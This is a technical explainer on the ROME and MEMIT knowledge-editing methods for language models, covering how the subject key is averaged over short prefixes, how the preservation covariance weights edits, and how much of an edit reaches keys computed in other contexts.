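# How ROME and MEMIT estimate a subject's key, and why the key differs at test time

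## What a rank-one edit changes and where the subject key comes from

Knowledge editing changes what a language model states about a fact by directly altering a few of its weights, without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, ROME's successor for large batches, and used it to write 10,000 facts into a model at once.

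ROME and MEMIT both start from the subject key, a vector that the model computes when it processes the name of the fact's subject. The edit changes how one layer (in ROME) or several layers (in MEMIT) respond to that key. But the model recomputes the key for every text, using the subject's name and all the text before it, so the key in later use may not match the one used for the edit.

### One token through one layer

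A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every attention layer and every MLP layer adds its output to it. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

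$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). The MLP's work divides into two parts:

$$k = \sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{l} + h_i^{l-1})\right), \qquad m_i^{l} = W k$$

The function $\gamma$ normalizes the incoming vector, the up-projection $W_{fc}$ expands it, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the result to give $k$. The down-projection $W$ then maps $k$ back to the size of the residual stream. The subject key is the value of $k$ at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME, the residual stream has 1,600 entries and $k$ has 6,400, so $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. ROME changes $W$ in one layer and leaves every other weight unchanged.

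The MLP handles each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and in these models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the last token of "Space Needle" reaches a middle layer, its residual stream includes the output of every attention layer below, which depends on all the text to the left. The same name therefore has different keys in "The Space Needle" and "On our last day we went up the Space Needle". Words to the right have no effect, so the key is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city or its architect.

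The key is computed differently in different model families. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model common in editing work, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so a layer's $k$ depends on the attention output of all lower layers but not on its own. Newer models usually have a gated MLP. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) gives the key in this case as the entry-by-entry product of two projections of the same input, $\sigma(W_{gate}u) \odot W_{up}u$. Mixture-of-experts models have many small MLPs per layer, each with its own key and down-projection, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

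The word "key" has a second meaning in this literature that is easy to trip over. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the name to each row of the first MLP matrix, so one layer of their model has 4,096 fixed keys. ROME's key is the whole vector of activations that those rows produce for one token. (The keys inside attention layers have nothing to do with either.)

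### The down-projection as a memory

Papers on model editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris.

To find out where to write it, Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Put a set of key vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the vectors that they should retrieve as the columns of $V$. Then $W$ stores the pairs if $WK \approx V$. If the keys are all at right angles to one another, recall can be exact. A layer with more keys than dimensions has to compromise, and the best compromise in squared error satisfies

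$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

ROME's derivation assumes that the trained $W$ is already such a solution (the MEMIT paper introduces this assumption with the word "suppose"). Nobody can look up the $K$ and $V$ that training supposedly stored, but the update needs only the sum $KK^T$. In place of that sum, the method can use the preservation covariance $C$, an average of $kk^T$ over Wikipedia text.

ROME and MEMIT take the key at the last token of the subject's name. Attention runs only backwards, so this is the first position where the model has the whole name available. Meng and colleagues identified this position by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it completes correctly, added noise to the subject's embeddings, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the right answer back. The noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average.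 Restoring a single state at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring stretches of ten layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. The decisive token sometimes comes earlier, as with the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, where it is in "Mitsubishi".

Later work has weakened the case for using causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that once the choice of layer is known, tracing results explain at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced recall in Qwen-based models mainly to early attention layers, whereas GPT and LLaMA models rely on MLPs. There is more direct evidence for the choice of token. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at combinations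 of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, and edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Editing at earlier or later tokens gave poor generalization, poor specificity or both.

### ROME's update, with the Space Needle

ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18 and needs a key and a value. To get the stored key, $k^*$, it runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different prefix, and averages the subject keys. Because these texts stop at the subject, the relation (here, location) affects only the value. Later papers sometimes describe $k^*$ as a key for subject and relation together; Maksimov and colleagues, for instance, write it as $k_{(s,r)}$.

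The value $v^*$ is the output that the layer should produce at the last subject token. Gradient descent finds it in at most 20 steps without changing any weights. The procedure replaces the MLP's output with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ until the model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", again with several prefixes placed before the prompt. A second term in the objective penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

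During this search the procedure puts $z$ into place by hand, whatever key the model happened to compute. So the search tunes $v^*$ to work behind all the prefixes on the condition that the layer really outputs it, and the weight change has to supply that condition. It does so exactly for one key only. Formally, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that

$$\text{minimizes } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

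The standard treatment with Lagrange multipliers adds one term to the earlier equation: $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting $WKK^T = VK^T$ removes the unknown $V$. What remains is $(\hat{W}-W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*T}$, with $C$ for $KK^T$, and hence

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

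The numerator $v^* - Wk^*$ is the difference between the desired output for the stored key and the layer's current output for it. Multiplying the row vector $(C^{-1}k^*)^T$ by an incoming key measures how closely that key resembles $k^*$, with less weight on directions in which the keys of ordinary text are large. The denominator is a scalar that scales the update so that $\hat{W}k^* = v^*$. Rescaling $C$ doesn't change the edit, because the factor cancels between the row vector and the denominator, so $C$ can be either an average or a sum over Wikipedia tokens.

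A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit can alter all 10.24 million entries of $W$, yet 1,600 numbers in $\Lambda$ and 6,400 in $C^{-1}k^*$ fix the entire change. For any key $k$ at all, the edited layer's output shifts by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = \Lambda \cdot (C^{-1}k^*)^T k$$

That is the vector $\Lambda$ times one number. The edited layer adds some multiple of $\Lambda$ at every token of every text, without checking for the name "Space Needle". The edit is good if the multiple is large when the text is about the Space Needle and close to zero otherwise. When the model is later prompted about the Space Needle, it produces a test key at the last subject token. If that test key is near $k^*$, the layer outputs something near $v^*$, attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "Paris".

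### MEMIT's softer constraint

Applying ROME over and over does not scale. After 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J it had an overall score of 50.3 out of 100, against 85.8 for MEMIT. Imposing all the equalities at once is no way out either, since thousands of hard constraints would probably conflict or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out. MEMIT drops the equality and adds the squared errors on the new facts to the squared errors on the old ones. With the stored keys of all edits as the columns of $K_E$ and the wanted outputs as the columns of $V_E$, the best change to the weights is

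$$\Delta = (V_E - WK_E)\,K_E^T\,(\lambda C + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is again the gap between desired and current outputs, now with one column per fact. The inverse balances ordinary text, represented by $C$, against the batch of edits, represented by $K_E K_E^T$. The MEMIT paper includes the factor $\lambda$ in its covariance matrix and sets $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. Unlike in ROME, the scale of this matrix matters, because a higher $\lambda$ protects unrelated facts better but weakens the edits.

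The constraint is soft even at the stored key $k^*$. For a batch of one, the formula produces a fraction $q/(\lambda + q)$ of the wanted correction there, where $q = k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*$. This fraction is always less than one.

MEMIT partly makes up for this by editing several layers in turn, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds the residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Then it works upward from layer 3. At each layer $l$, it divides the remaining gap between the current and target vectors at layer 8 by $8 - l + 1$ and solves for a weight change that contributes that much. The intended contribution is a sixth of the total at layer 3, a fifth of the remaining five sixths (another sixth) at layer 4, and so on, until layer 8 covers the rest. Since each change alters the input to higher layers, MEMIT recomputes activations after every step.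 A subject therefore has six stored keys in GPT-J, one per layer, and a text that shifts the subject's representation can shift its key at all six layers.

Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalizes better than MEMIT when the number of edits is small, and attributed this to ROME's hard constraint, which MEMIT replaces with a soft one. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, ran a more controlled comparison, limiting both methods to single edits in a single layer and using a more stable variant of ROME. On 1,000 facts the overall scores were almost identical in GPT-2 XL (89.6 and 89.5) and in GPT-J (92.3 for both). In Llama-2 7B, MEMIT's success on rephrased prompts was five points lower than ROME's (91.7 against 96.7), so the penalty for the soft constraint varies by model. MEMIT is still widely used as a reference method, and *Generalizable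 Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent its family.

### How researchers score an edit

Most of the numbers in this field come from two datasets. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset with true answers. In one record, the question is what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned, and the edit inserts 1958. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is the model's top prediction for the editing prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share for a reworded prompt, and specificity is accuracy on an unrelated question drawn at random. Specificity is an insensitive measure of side effects, because a random question is unlikely to involve whatever the edit disturbed. GPT-2 XL scores 24.2% on it both before any edit and after ROME.

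Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, with 21,919 records, to be harder. Its facts are false, so the model starts out preferring the true answer, and its specificity prompts ask about neighboring subjects. For the Space Needle, a neighbor would be another Seattle landmark, which should stay in Seattle. The scores compare two probabilities:

- Efficacy is how often the new object (Paris) beats the old one (Seattle) on the editing prompt.
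- The paraphrase score is how often it does so on rewordings.
- Specificity, or neighborhood score, is how often the old object still beats the new one for the neighbors.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 on these, with 78.1 as the neighborhood score of the unedited model.

The score counts an edit as a success whenever the new object is more probable than the old one, whatever the margin, and the margins differ more between prompt types than the scores do. The new object led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points of probability on the editing prompts and 62.7 on the paraphrases. Part of that drop may come from the key. In one CounterFact record, the editing prompt is "Percy Snow, the", with the subject at the very start of the text. A paraphrase prompt puts an unrelated sentence about the Indomalayan realm before the name, so the two prompts give different test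 keys for the same man. They also word the relation differently after the name, which affects how later layers use the layer's output, so the margins alone don't show how much of the drop comes from the key.

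## How the stored key is averaged over short prefixes

ROME and MEMIT average the subject's key over several short texts because the key changes with the text before the subject's name. Meng and colleagues wanted the average to account for the different contexts in which the subject could later appear. In ROME's default settings, none of these texts is longer than ten tokens.

### From prefixes to one vector

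For a subject $s$, the estimate takes four steps:

1. The model generates $N$ short texts, the prefixes $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The subject and the new fact play no part in this.
2. The method appends the subject's name to each prefix.
3. It runs the model on each text and reads the subject key at the last token of the name, in the layer that the edit will change.
4. It averages the $N$ keys entry by entry.

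As a formula, with $+$ for joining two pieces of text and $k(\cdot)$ for the key at the last subject token:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

MEMIT applies the same formula at every layer it edits. The estimate needs no gradients and takes little compute. A ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, including the search for the value, takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

One public version of ROME's code inserts a period after each prefix. The model stops generating a prefix at a fixed length, so the prefix can easily break off mid-sentence. If the model extends "Because" to "Because the weather was", for example, the text for the Space Needle becomes "Because the weather was. Space Needle". The name then starts a new sentence after an unrelated fragment, which few people would write.

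Descriptions of the method differ on what follows each prefix. The formulas in the ROME and MEMIT papers use the name alone, while *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes MEMIT as using the whole editing prompt. Text after the name cannot affect its key, so for "The Space Needle is located in the city of" the two versions differ only by the word "The". The difference is larger when the prompt mentions the relation before the name. For example, one CounterFact record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow with the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". A key taken from the whole prompt has "The headquarters of" in its context and can carry information about the relation. It should therefore fit the editing prompt better than a key taken from the name alone, but it is probably a worse fit for a rewording that starts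 with the name, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".

### How many prefixes, and which

The main text of the ROME paper describes the prefixes as 50 random token sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20 texts, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. The published results almost certainly used the second version, since the MEMIT paper repeats it when listing the default settings of ROME's released code.

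That paper says MEMIT uses random prefixes but doesn't give their number or length. Park and colleagues say that each prefix starts with one of a few fixed words, such as "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You", and that the model generates the rest. The public version of ROME's code mentioned above uses the same five words and generates the same number of continuations for each, so ten prefixes per length means two per starting word. The code also adds the name without a prefix to the list.

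It generates the prefixes only once per session, then reuses them for every subject and for the value search. A run of thousands of edits can therefore depend on one random sample of about twenty prefixes. If that sample shifts keys in some direction, it may shift the stored keys of all the subjects similarly, and averaging results over many edits will not cancel the effect.

One version of later editing code starts the prefixes from "I", "You", "Because", "Yes" and "Q: ", and leaves out the period. It finds the continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable texts, whereas ROME samples at random. It uses the prefixes to vary the prompts on which it trains an edit and doesn't average keys over them.

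### What ROME's ablation could detect

Meng and colleagues tried four sets of prefixes for ROME and compared the overall CounterFact score, which is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity.

| Prefixes | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Ten of 5 tokens, ten of 10 (default) | 89.2 |
| Default plus ten of 50 tokens | 89.3 |
| Thirty of 5 tokens, thirty of 10 | 89.2 |

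Prefixes raise the overall score by about three points, but using longer prefixes or more of them doesn't raise it further. The difference between 89.2 and 89.3 is noise, because the specificity score alone has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.7 points, or about ±0.3 in the overall score.

The ablation reports only the overall score, which is a harmonic mean, so the three-point drop without prefixes could come from a larger drop in one of its component scores. If the paraphrase score accounted for the whole loss, it would have fallen from 96.4 to about 86. ROME also uses prefixes when searching for the value, and the ablation doesn't separate the two uses, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a better key.

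It also does not compare one prefix with twenty. Without a prefix, the name can stand at the start of the text, where keys are unusual. Perhaps most of the gain comes from having any text before the name, and averaging over twenty prefixes adds little more.

CounterFact is a poor test of whether longer prefixes help, because its prompts rarely have much text before the subject. The flat result for 50-token prefixes is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't matter. The prompts come from one-sentence templates. In the Gazi University record, three words precede the name in the editing prompt, three in one paraphrase, and none in the other. Some paraphrase prompts, like the one about Percy Snow, begin with an unrelated sentence, but the default prefixes already supply short, unrelated text.

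There was also little room for improvement. With default prefixes, efficacy was already at its maximum. If longer prefixes had made every paraphrase succeed, the overall score would have risen only from 89.2 to 90.2, with specificity unchanged. The specificity prompts concern other subjects, so a more representative key for the edited subject would improve specificity only indirectly. A wider margin for the new object would not have raised the scores, because they don't measure margins.

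Finally, the long prefixes supplied only ten of the thirty keys, so two thirds of the average still came from the short ones. The ablation is good evidence that ROME should use some prefixes, but it only weakly supports any particular choice of prefixes for a model that people use on long documents.

### Sampling error and bias

An average over prefixes can be wrong for two reasons. The first is sampling error, since another random draw of finitely many prefixes would give a slightly different average. The second is bias, since the prefixes differ systematically from the texts in which people later mention the subject. This bias would remain even with infinitely many prefixes.

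Take a single entry of the key, with invented numbers. After short generated prefixes it has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. In long documents its mean is 0.7. If the stored entry is an average over $N$ independent short prefixes, its expected squared distance from the mean in documents is

$$(1.0 - 0.7)^2 + \frac{0.4^2}{N} = 0.09 + \frac{0.16}{N}$$

The 0.09 is the squared bias, and the other term is the sampling variance. With one prefix the total is 0.25, mostly from sampling. With 20 prefixes it is 0.098, and bias accounts for 92% of that. Going from 20 to 60 prefixes lowers the total only to 0.093, and adding more short prefixes cannot bring it below 0.09.

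Suppose we add ten long prefixes whose mean is 0.7, the same as for documents, and whose standard deviation is the same as for the original 20. The expected average moves from 1.0 to 0.9. For documents, the squared bias falls to 0.04 and the expected squared error to about 0.045, less than half of what it was. But if the test texts are short, as in a benchmark of short prompts, and have a mean of 1.0, the added prefixes introduce a bias, and the expected squared error rises from 0.008 to about 0.015.

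A real key has thousands of entries, and their squared errors add up in the same way. Individual test keys also vary around their own mean, so no single stored key, not even a perfect estimate of that mean, can match them all.

The $1/N$ rule assumes independent draws. Beam search tends to return similar texts, so averaging ten of its prefixes reduces noise less than averaging ten independent ones. The starting words are also fixed in advance. As the model generates more continuations of "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You", their average converges on the mean for texts that begin with those words, and any difference between that mean and the mean for real texts is bias.

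Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, used ROME in a setting where both sampling error and bias should be very small. They edited a two-layer transformer that they had trained on artificial sequences about 2,048 entities, each a single token. They averaged each key over 100,000 random contexts of 2 to 10 tokens, 5,000 times ROME's default number, and used 100 contexts for the value. Their model reads at most 16 tokens at a time, so these contexts cover much of what can come before an entity, and their test prompts also put random contexts before it. Averaging over this many contexts makes sampling error negligible, but it would not reduce bias in a large language model, whose users can put thousands of tokens of any kind before a name.

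ROME's edits damaged other facts even when the key was well estimated. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts their model had learned wrongly, accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same fell by about 23 points on average.

### The average is shorter than the keys it averages

Averaging changes the length of the key as well as its direction. When vectors point in different directions, parts of them cancel, and the mean comes out shorter. For any set of $N$ keys $k_j$ with mean $k^*$,

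$$\|k^*\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \|k_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \|k_j - k^*\|^2$$

The squared length of the mean key equals the average squared length of the keys minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The spread is positive unless all the keys are identical.

Suppose that every key has length 1 and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The average of $N$ keys then has a squared length of $0.8 + 0.2/N$. For 20 keys this is 0.81, so the stored key has length 0.9. For 60 keys the length is 0.896, and it approaches 0.894 as $N$ grows. Adding prefixes doesn't restore the lost length, because the loss reflects real differences between contexts.

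In the same example, averaging improves the direction of the stored key. A new key from the same population has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any one of the old keys, but about 0.89 with the average of 20. Averaging helps because it keeps what the contexts have in common and dampens what is peculiar to each. This benefit applies only to new keys that resemble the old ones. If long documents shift the key in a direction that short prefixes never produce, the average won't include that shift.

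The stored key $k^*$, the only key at which ROME's edit is exact, may also be a vector that the model never produces. The procedure averages activations after the MLP's nonlinearity, so a neuron that is active after one prefix in twenty and inactive after the rest contributes a twentieth of its activation to $k^*$. In a real text, the neuron would be either active or inactive.

### Prefixes that name the subject or the object

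Park and colleagues compared different types of prefix more directly. They argue that texts starting with common words have little influence on the fact in question, so preparing an edit with them exposes it to too narrow a range of contexts. They instead use sentences that contain the subject, the old object or the new object. For an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the sentences would be about Jordan, basketball or soccer.

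For 1,000 CounterFact edits, value vectors from the third MLP layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, varied considerably more after sentences containing the subject or objects than after MEMIT's common-word prefixes. The content of the preceding text therefore affects what the model computes at the subject, even when that text is only a sentence long.

This evidence about the stored key is indirect, because Park and colleagues measured values. If a value is the MLP's output $Wk$, two different values imply two different keys. But the size of the difference between the values doesn't tell us the size of the difference between the keys, because $W$ amplifies some directions of the key and suppresses others. In this model $W$ maps 14,336 entries to 4,096, so at least 10,240 dimensions of the key don't affect the output. They can still affect the edit, because its strength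 depends on the key's match with $C^{-1}k^*$, whatever the original $W$ does with those directions. Elsewhere in the paper, "value vector" means the whole hidden state at the subject's last token. If it has that meaning in this measurement, some of the variance comes from attention and from the layers below.

The stored key is only the mean of the keys computed with different prefixes, so it contains no information about their variance. Two sets of prefixes could produce very different spreads around the same average key, and ROME would make the same edit with either, given the same value. A small spread also doesn't guarantee a good average, because twenty similar fragments can all produce nearly the same key and that key can still differ from the one in real use.

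More varied prefixes also increase sampling error, though modestly. In the numerical example above, doubling the standard deviation to 0.8 raises the sampling variance with 20 prefixes from 0.008 to 0.032, still well below the squared bias of 0.09. A more representative mean would be worth the added variance in that case.

The measured variance hardly grew with more prefixes, even with 18. This is expected, because adding sentences of the same type only samples the same spread again. Park and colleagues chose 15 sentences for CoRE, the editing method they built on these prefixes, with five each for the subject, the old object and the new object.

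## How much of an edit reaches a different key, and what the Wikipedia covariance does

ROME's edit is exact only at the stored key $k^*$. At a test key $k$, the layer adds some fraction of the intended correction, and this fraction depends on $k$, $k^*$ and the preservation covariance $C$.

### The share of a ROME edit at a test key

With $\Lambda$ written out, the edited layer's output is the old output plus a multiple of the correction $v^* - Wk^*$:

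$$\hat{W}k = Wk + f(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad f(k) = \frac{k^TC^{-1}k^*}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The number $f$ is the normalized whitened similarity. At the stored key, $f = 1$ and the layer outputs $v^*$. At a key with $f = 0.5$, the layer adds half the correction. When $f$ is above 1, the layer adds more than the full correction, and when $f$ is negative, the edit moves the output away from the new fact.

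"Whitened" keys have been multiplied by $C^{-1/2}$. This change of coordinates makes the average of $kk^T$ over Wikipedia text equal to the identity matrix, so keys have the same mean square along every direction. The numerator of $f$ is the dot product of the two whitened keys. It depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them, so a test key twice as long gets twice the edit.

Now write the test key as $k^* + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the key drift, and write $q$ for $k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*$. The layer then misses its target by

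$$\hat{W}k - v^* = W\delta + (f-1)(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad f - 1 = \frac{\delta^TC^{-1}k^*}{q}$$

The term $W\delta$ is the unedited layer's response to a change of context. The other term is the missing part of the edit, and it depends only on the component of the drift along $C^{-1}k^*$. In GPT-2 XL, the key can move in the remaining 6,399 dimensions without changing $f$.

Since $f$ is linear in $k$ and $k^*$ is the mean of the keys computed with the prefixes, $f$ averages exactly 1 over those prefixes. Averaging makes $k^*$ shorter than the individual keys, but this doesn't weaken the edit, because the denominator of $f$ shrinks too. In the earlier example of unit-length keys with pairwise cosines of 0.8, if $C$ is the identity, a new key from the same population has an expected $f$ of 0.8/0.81, or about 0.99. If the average in real documents were far below that, it would mean that the documents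 shift the key in a way the prefixes did not.

### MEMIT's lower starting point

For a single edit in a single layer, MEMIT's weight change is $(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*T}(\lambda C + k^*k^{*T})^{-1}$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term. Applying it, with $C_0 = \lambda C$, shows that the edit adds

$$\Delta k = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^TC_0^{-1}k^*}{1 + k^{*T}C_0^{-1}k^*}$$

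The denominator is often written as $1 + k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*$, with $\lambda$ already included in the covariance. With $\lambda$ written separately, the share of the edit that reaches $k$ is $f(k)$ times $q/(\lambda + q)$, where $q/(\lambda + q)$ is the fraction that MEMIT applies at the stored key. Drift therefore removes the same proportion of the edit as in ROME.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts ROME and MEMIT into one objective, with a weight $\lambda_1$ on the new key-value pairs and $\lambda_2$ on the old ones. For one edit, the denominator is then $\lambda_2/\lambda_1 + q$. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ goes to zero, which leaves ROME.

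Over the tokens used to estimate $C$, the average of $k^TC^{-1}k$ is exactly the number of entries in a key, because it equals the trace of $C^{-1}C$. For GPT-J that is 16,384. If a stored key had this average value of $q$, then with $\lambda$ = 15,000 the extra term would reduce the correction a single layer delivers at that key to 52% of the assigned amount. Real values of $q$ may differ a good deal, since the last token of a name is not an average token and averaging over prefixes lowers $q$.

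MEMIT measures the remaining gap only on the texts prepared for the edit, so the higher layers can make up for a shortfall only on those texts. They don't compensate if the share of the edit that reaches the key is low only after some other text.

In a larger batch, the inverse also includes the keys of the other edits. These keys lower the response in their directions, so the share of a subject's edit that reaches a test key depends partly on which other subjects MEMIT edits in the same batch.

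### Estimating the covariance

For ROME, Meng and colleagues ran random articles from the May 1, 2020 Wikipedia snapshot through the model, each up to the model's maximum input length, and collected the MLP activations at every token until they had 100,000 vectors. $C$ therefore reflects activations at commas and function words, and at tokens with hundreds of words before them, whereas the stored key comes from texts with at most ten tokens before the name.

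The average is also uncentered, meaning that the mean key is not subtracted first. If keys at all tokens share a component, it counts as a direction in which keys from text are large, so $C^{-1}$ gives it little weight.

The amount of text is less clear than the ROME paper suggests. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original MEMIT computation used about 44 million tokens per layer. On one GPU, this takes 36 hours for the edited layers of GPT-J and 40 for those of Llama-2 7B. The figures of 44 million tokens and 100,000 pieces of text may describe the same procedure, since that would be 440 tokens per piece.

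Far fewer tokens are enough to estimate the covariance. The sum of $kk^T$ has an inverse only if it includes as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, so GPT-2 XL needs at least about 6,400 tokens and GPT-J about 16,400. Gupta and colleagues found that using only this minimum impaired editing, but with twice as many tokens, about 32,000 for GPT-J, CounterFact scores were nearly identical to those with 44 million.

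Llama-2 7B needed more. In batches of up to ten edits, MEMIT's matrix sometimes could not be inverted at low token counts, which suggests that many of the sampled keys were strongly correlated. Adding a small regularization term fixed this. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum for all models, which is still under 0.4% of the original amount.

This result also bears on how precisely $C$ must be estimated. When the true covariance is the identity and the estimate uses twice as many independent Gaussian samples as dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimate's smallest eigenvalue will be about 0.09 instead of 1. The inverse can then be wrong by a factor of more than ten in some directions. Wikipedia tokens are neither independent nor Gaussian, but if errors of roughly this size leave the scores unchanged, CounterFact is not sensitive to the fine details of $C^{-1}$.

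### A worked example with two dimensions

Suppose keys have two entries and $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. In ordinary text, a key's first entry is large and its second is small. The stored key is $k^* = (1, 0.1)$. Then $C^{-1}k^* = (1, 10)$ and $q = 1 + 1 = 2$, so the small second entry contributes half of $q$.

| Key | Cosine with $k^*$ | $f$ with $C$ | $f$ with $C = I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
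| Stored key (1, 0.1) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same subject, second entry lost (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Same subject, first entry halved (0.5, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated subject (1, −0.1) | 0.980 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The key (1, 0) is almost parallel to the stored key, yet it gets only half of the edit. With the identity matrix $I$ in place of $C$, it would get 99%, but the unrelated subject, which gets none of the edit with $C$, would get 98%. The two subjects differ only in the small second entry, so an edit that separates them has to rely on that entry, and a new context that changes the entry can weaken the edit.

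$C$ doesn't always make an edit less robust, however. The key (0.5, 0.1) has the same cosine with $k^*$ as (1, 0), to three decimals, but it differs from $k^*$ in the large first entry. It gets 75% of the edit with $C$ and only 50% with $I$. Whether the covariance makes an edit more or less robust depends on whether changes of context move the key in directions where Wikipedia text varies a lot or a little, which can't be determined from cosines between keys.

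Using $C$ provably gives the best specificity, measured by the average of $f^2$ over the tokens used to estimate $C$. That average is $1/q$, and no other weighting of the entries of $k$ makes it smaller while keeping $f(k^*) = 1$. In the example, the average is 0.5 with $C$ and 0.98 with $I$. For a stored key in GPT-2 XL with the average $q$ of 6,400, ordinary tokens would typically receive 1/80, or 1.25%, of the edit (root-mean-square). The quantity that ROME minimizes contains no term for the subject's other keys, so any robustness to new contexts is a by-product.

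### Bounds for equivalent and unrelated prompts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turned the conflict between robustness and specificity into two inequalities. They consider a simplified model in which a single attention layer carries the edited layer's output to the final prediction. Let $w_{old}$ and $w_{new}$ be the output embeddings of the old and new answers, and $W_V$ the value matrix of the attention layer. For every key $k_s$ that stands for the edited subject, the whitened similarity must satisfy

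$$k_s^TC^{-1}k^* \;\ge\; \beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{new} - w_{old})^TW_V\|\,\|v^*\|}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead before the edit, measured in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), and $\epsilon_2$ is the lead that the new answer should have afterwards. A lead of 2.3 gives a probability of roughly 90% if only two answers compete. For every unrelated key $k_o$, the requirement is

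$$|k_o^TC^{-1}k^*| \;\le\; \beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w\|w - w_{new}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v^*\|}$$

where $\epsilon_3$ is the lead of the correct answer over the edit's new answer on the unrelated prompt.

Yan and colleagues present both as conditions for a successful edit, but the first is necessary for the edit to work, while the second is sufficient to protect the answers for unrelated keys. In this simplified model, an edit always fails if its similarity is below $\beta_{\min}$, and it can still fail above that threshold if $v^*$ points in an unhelpful direction. For an unrelated key, a similarity below $\beta_{\max}$ guarantees that the edit's answer doesn't overtake the correct one, though a similarity above it may also do no harm.

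The proofs assume that the value at a test key is the whitened similarity times $v^*$, which leaves out ROME's denominator and the layer's original output. Using $f(k)(v^* - Wk^*)$ instead gives bounds of the same form on $f$, with the length of $v^*$ replaced by the length of $v^* - Wk^*$.

This length appears in both bounds, so doubling the correction halves both the similarity that an equivalent prompt needs and the highest similarity that is guaranteed safe for an unrelated prompt. The ratio $\beta_{\max}/\beta_{\min}$ doesn't change, and it can never exceed $\epsilon_3/(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2)$. If the unrelated fact has a lead of 2 logits and the edit has to shift its own answer by 6, an equivalent key needs at least three times the similarity that is guaranteed safe for an unrelated one.

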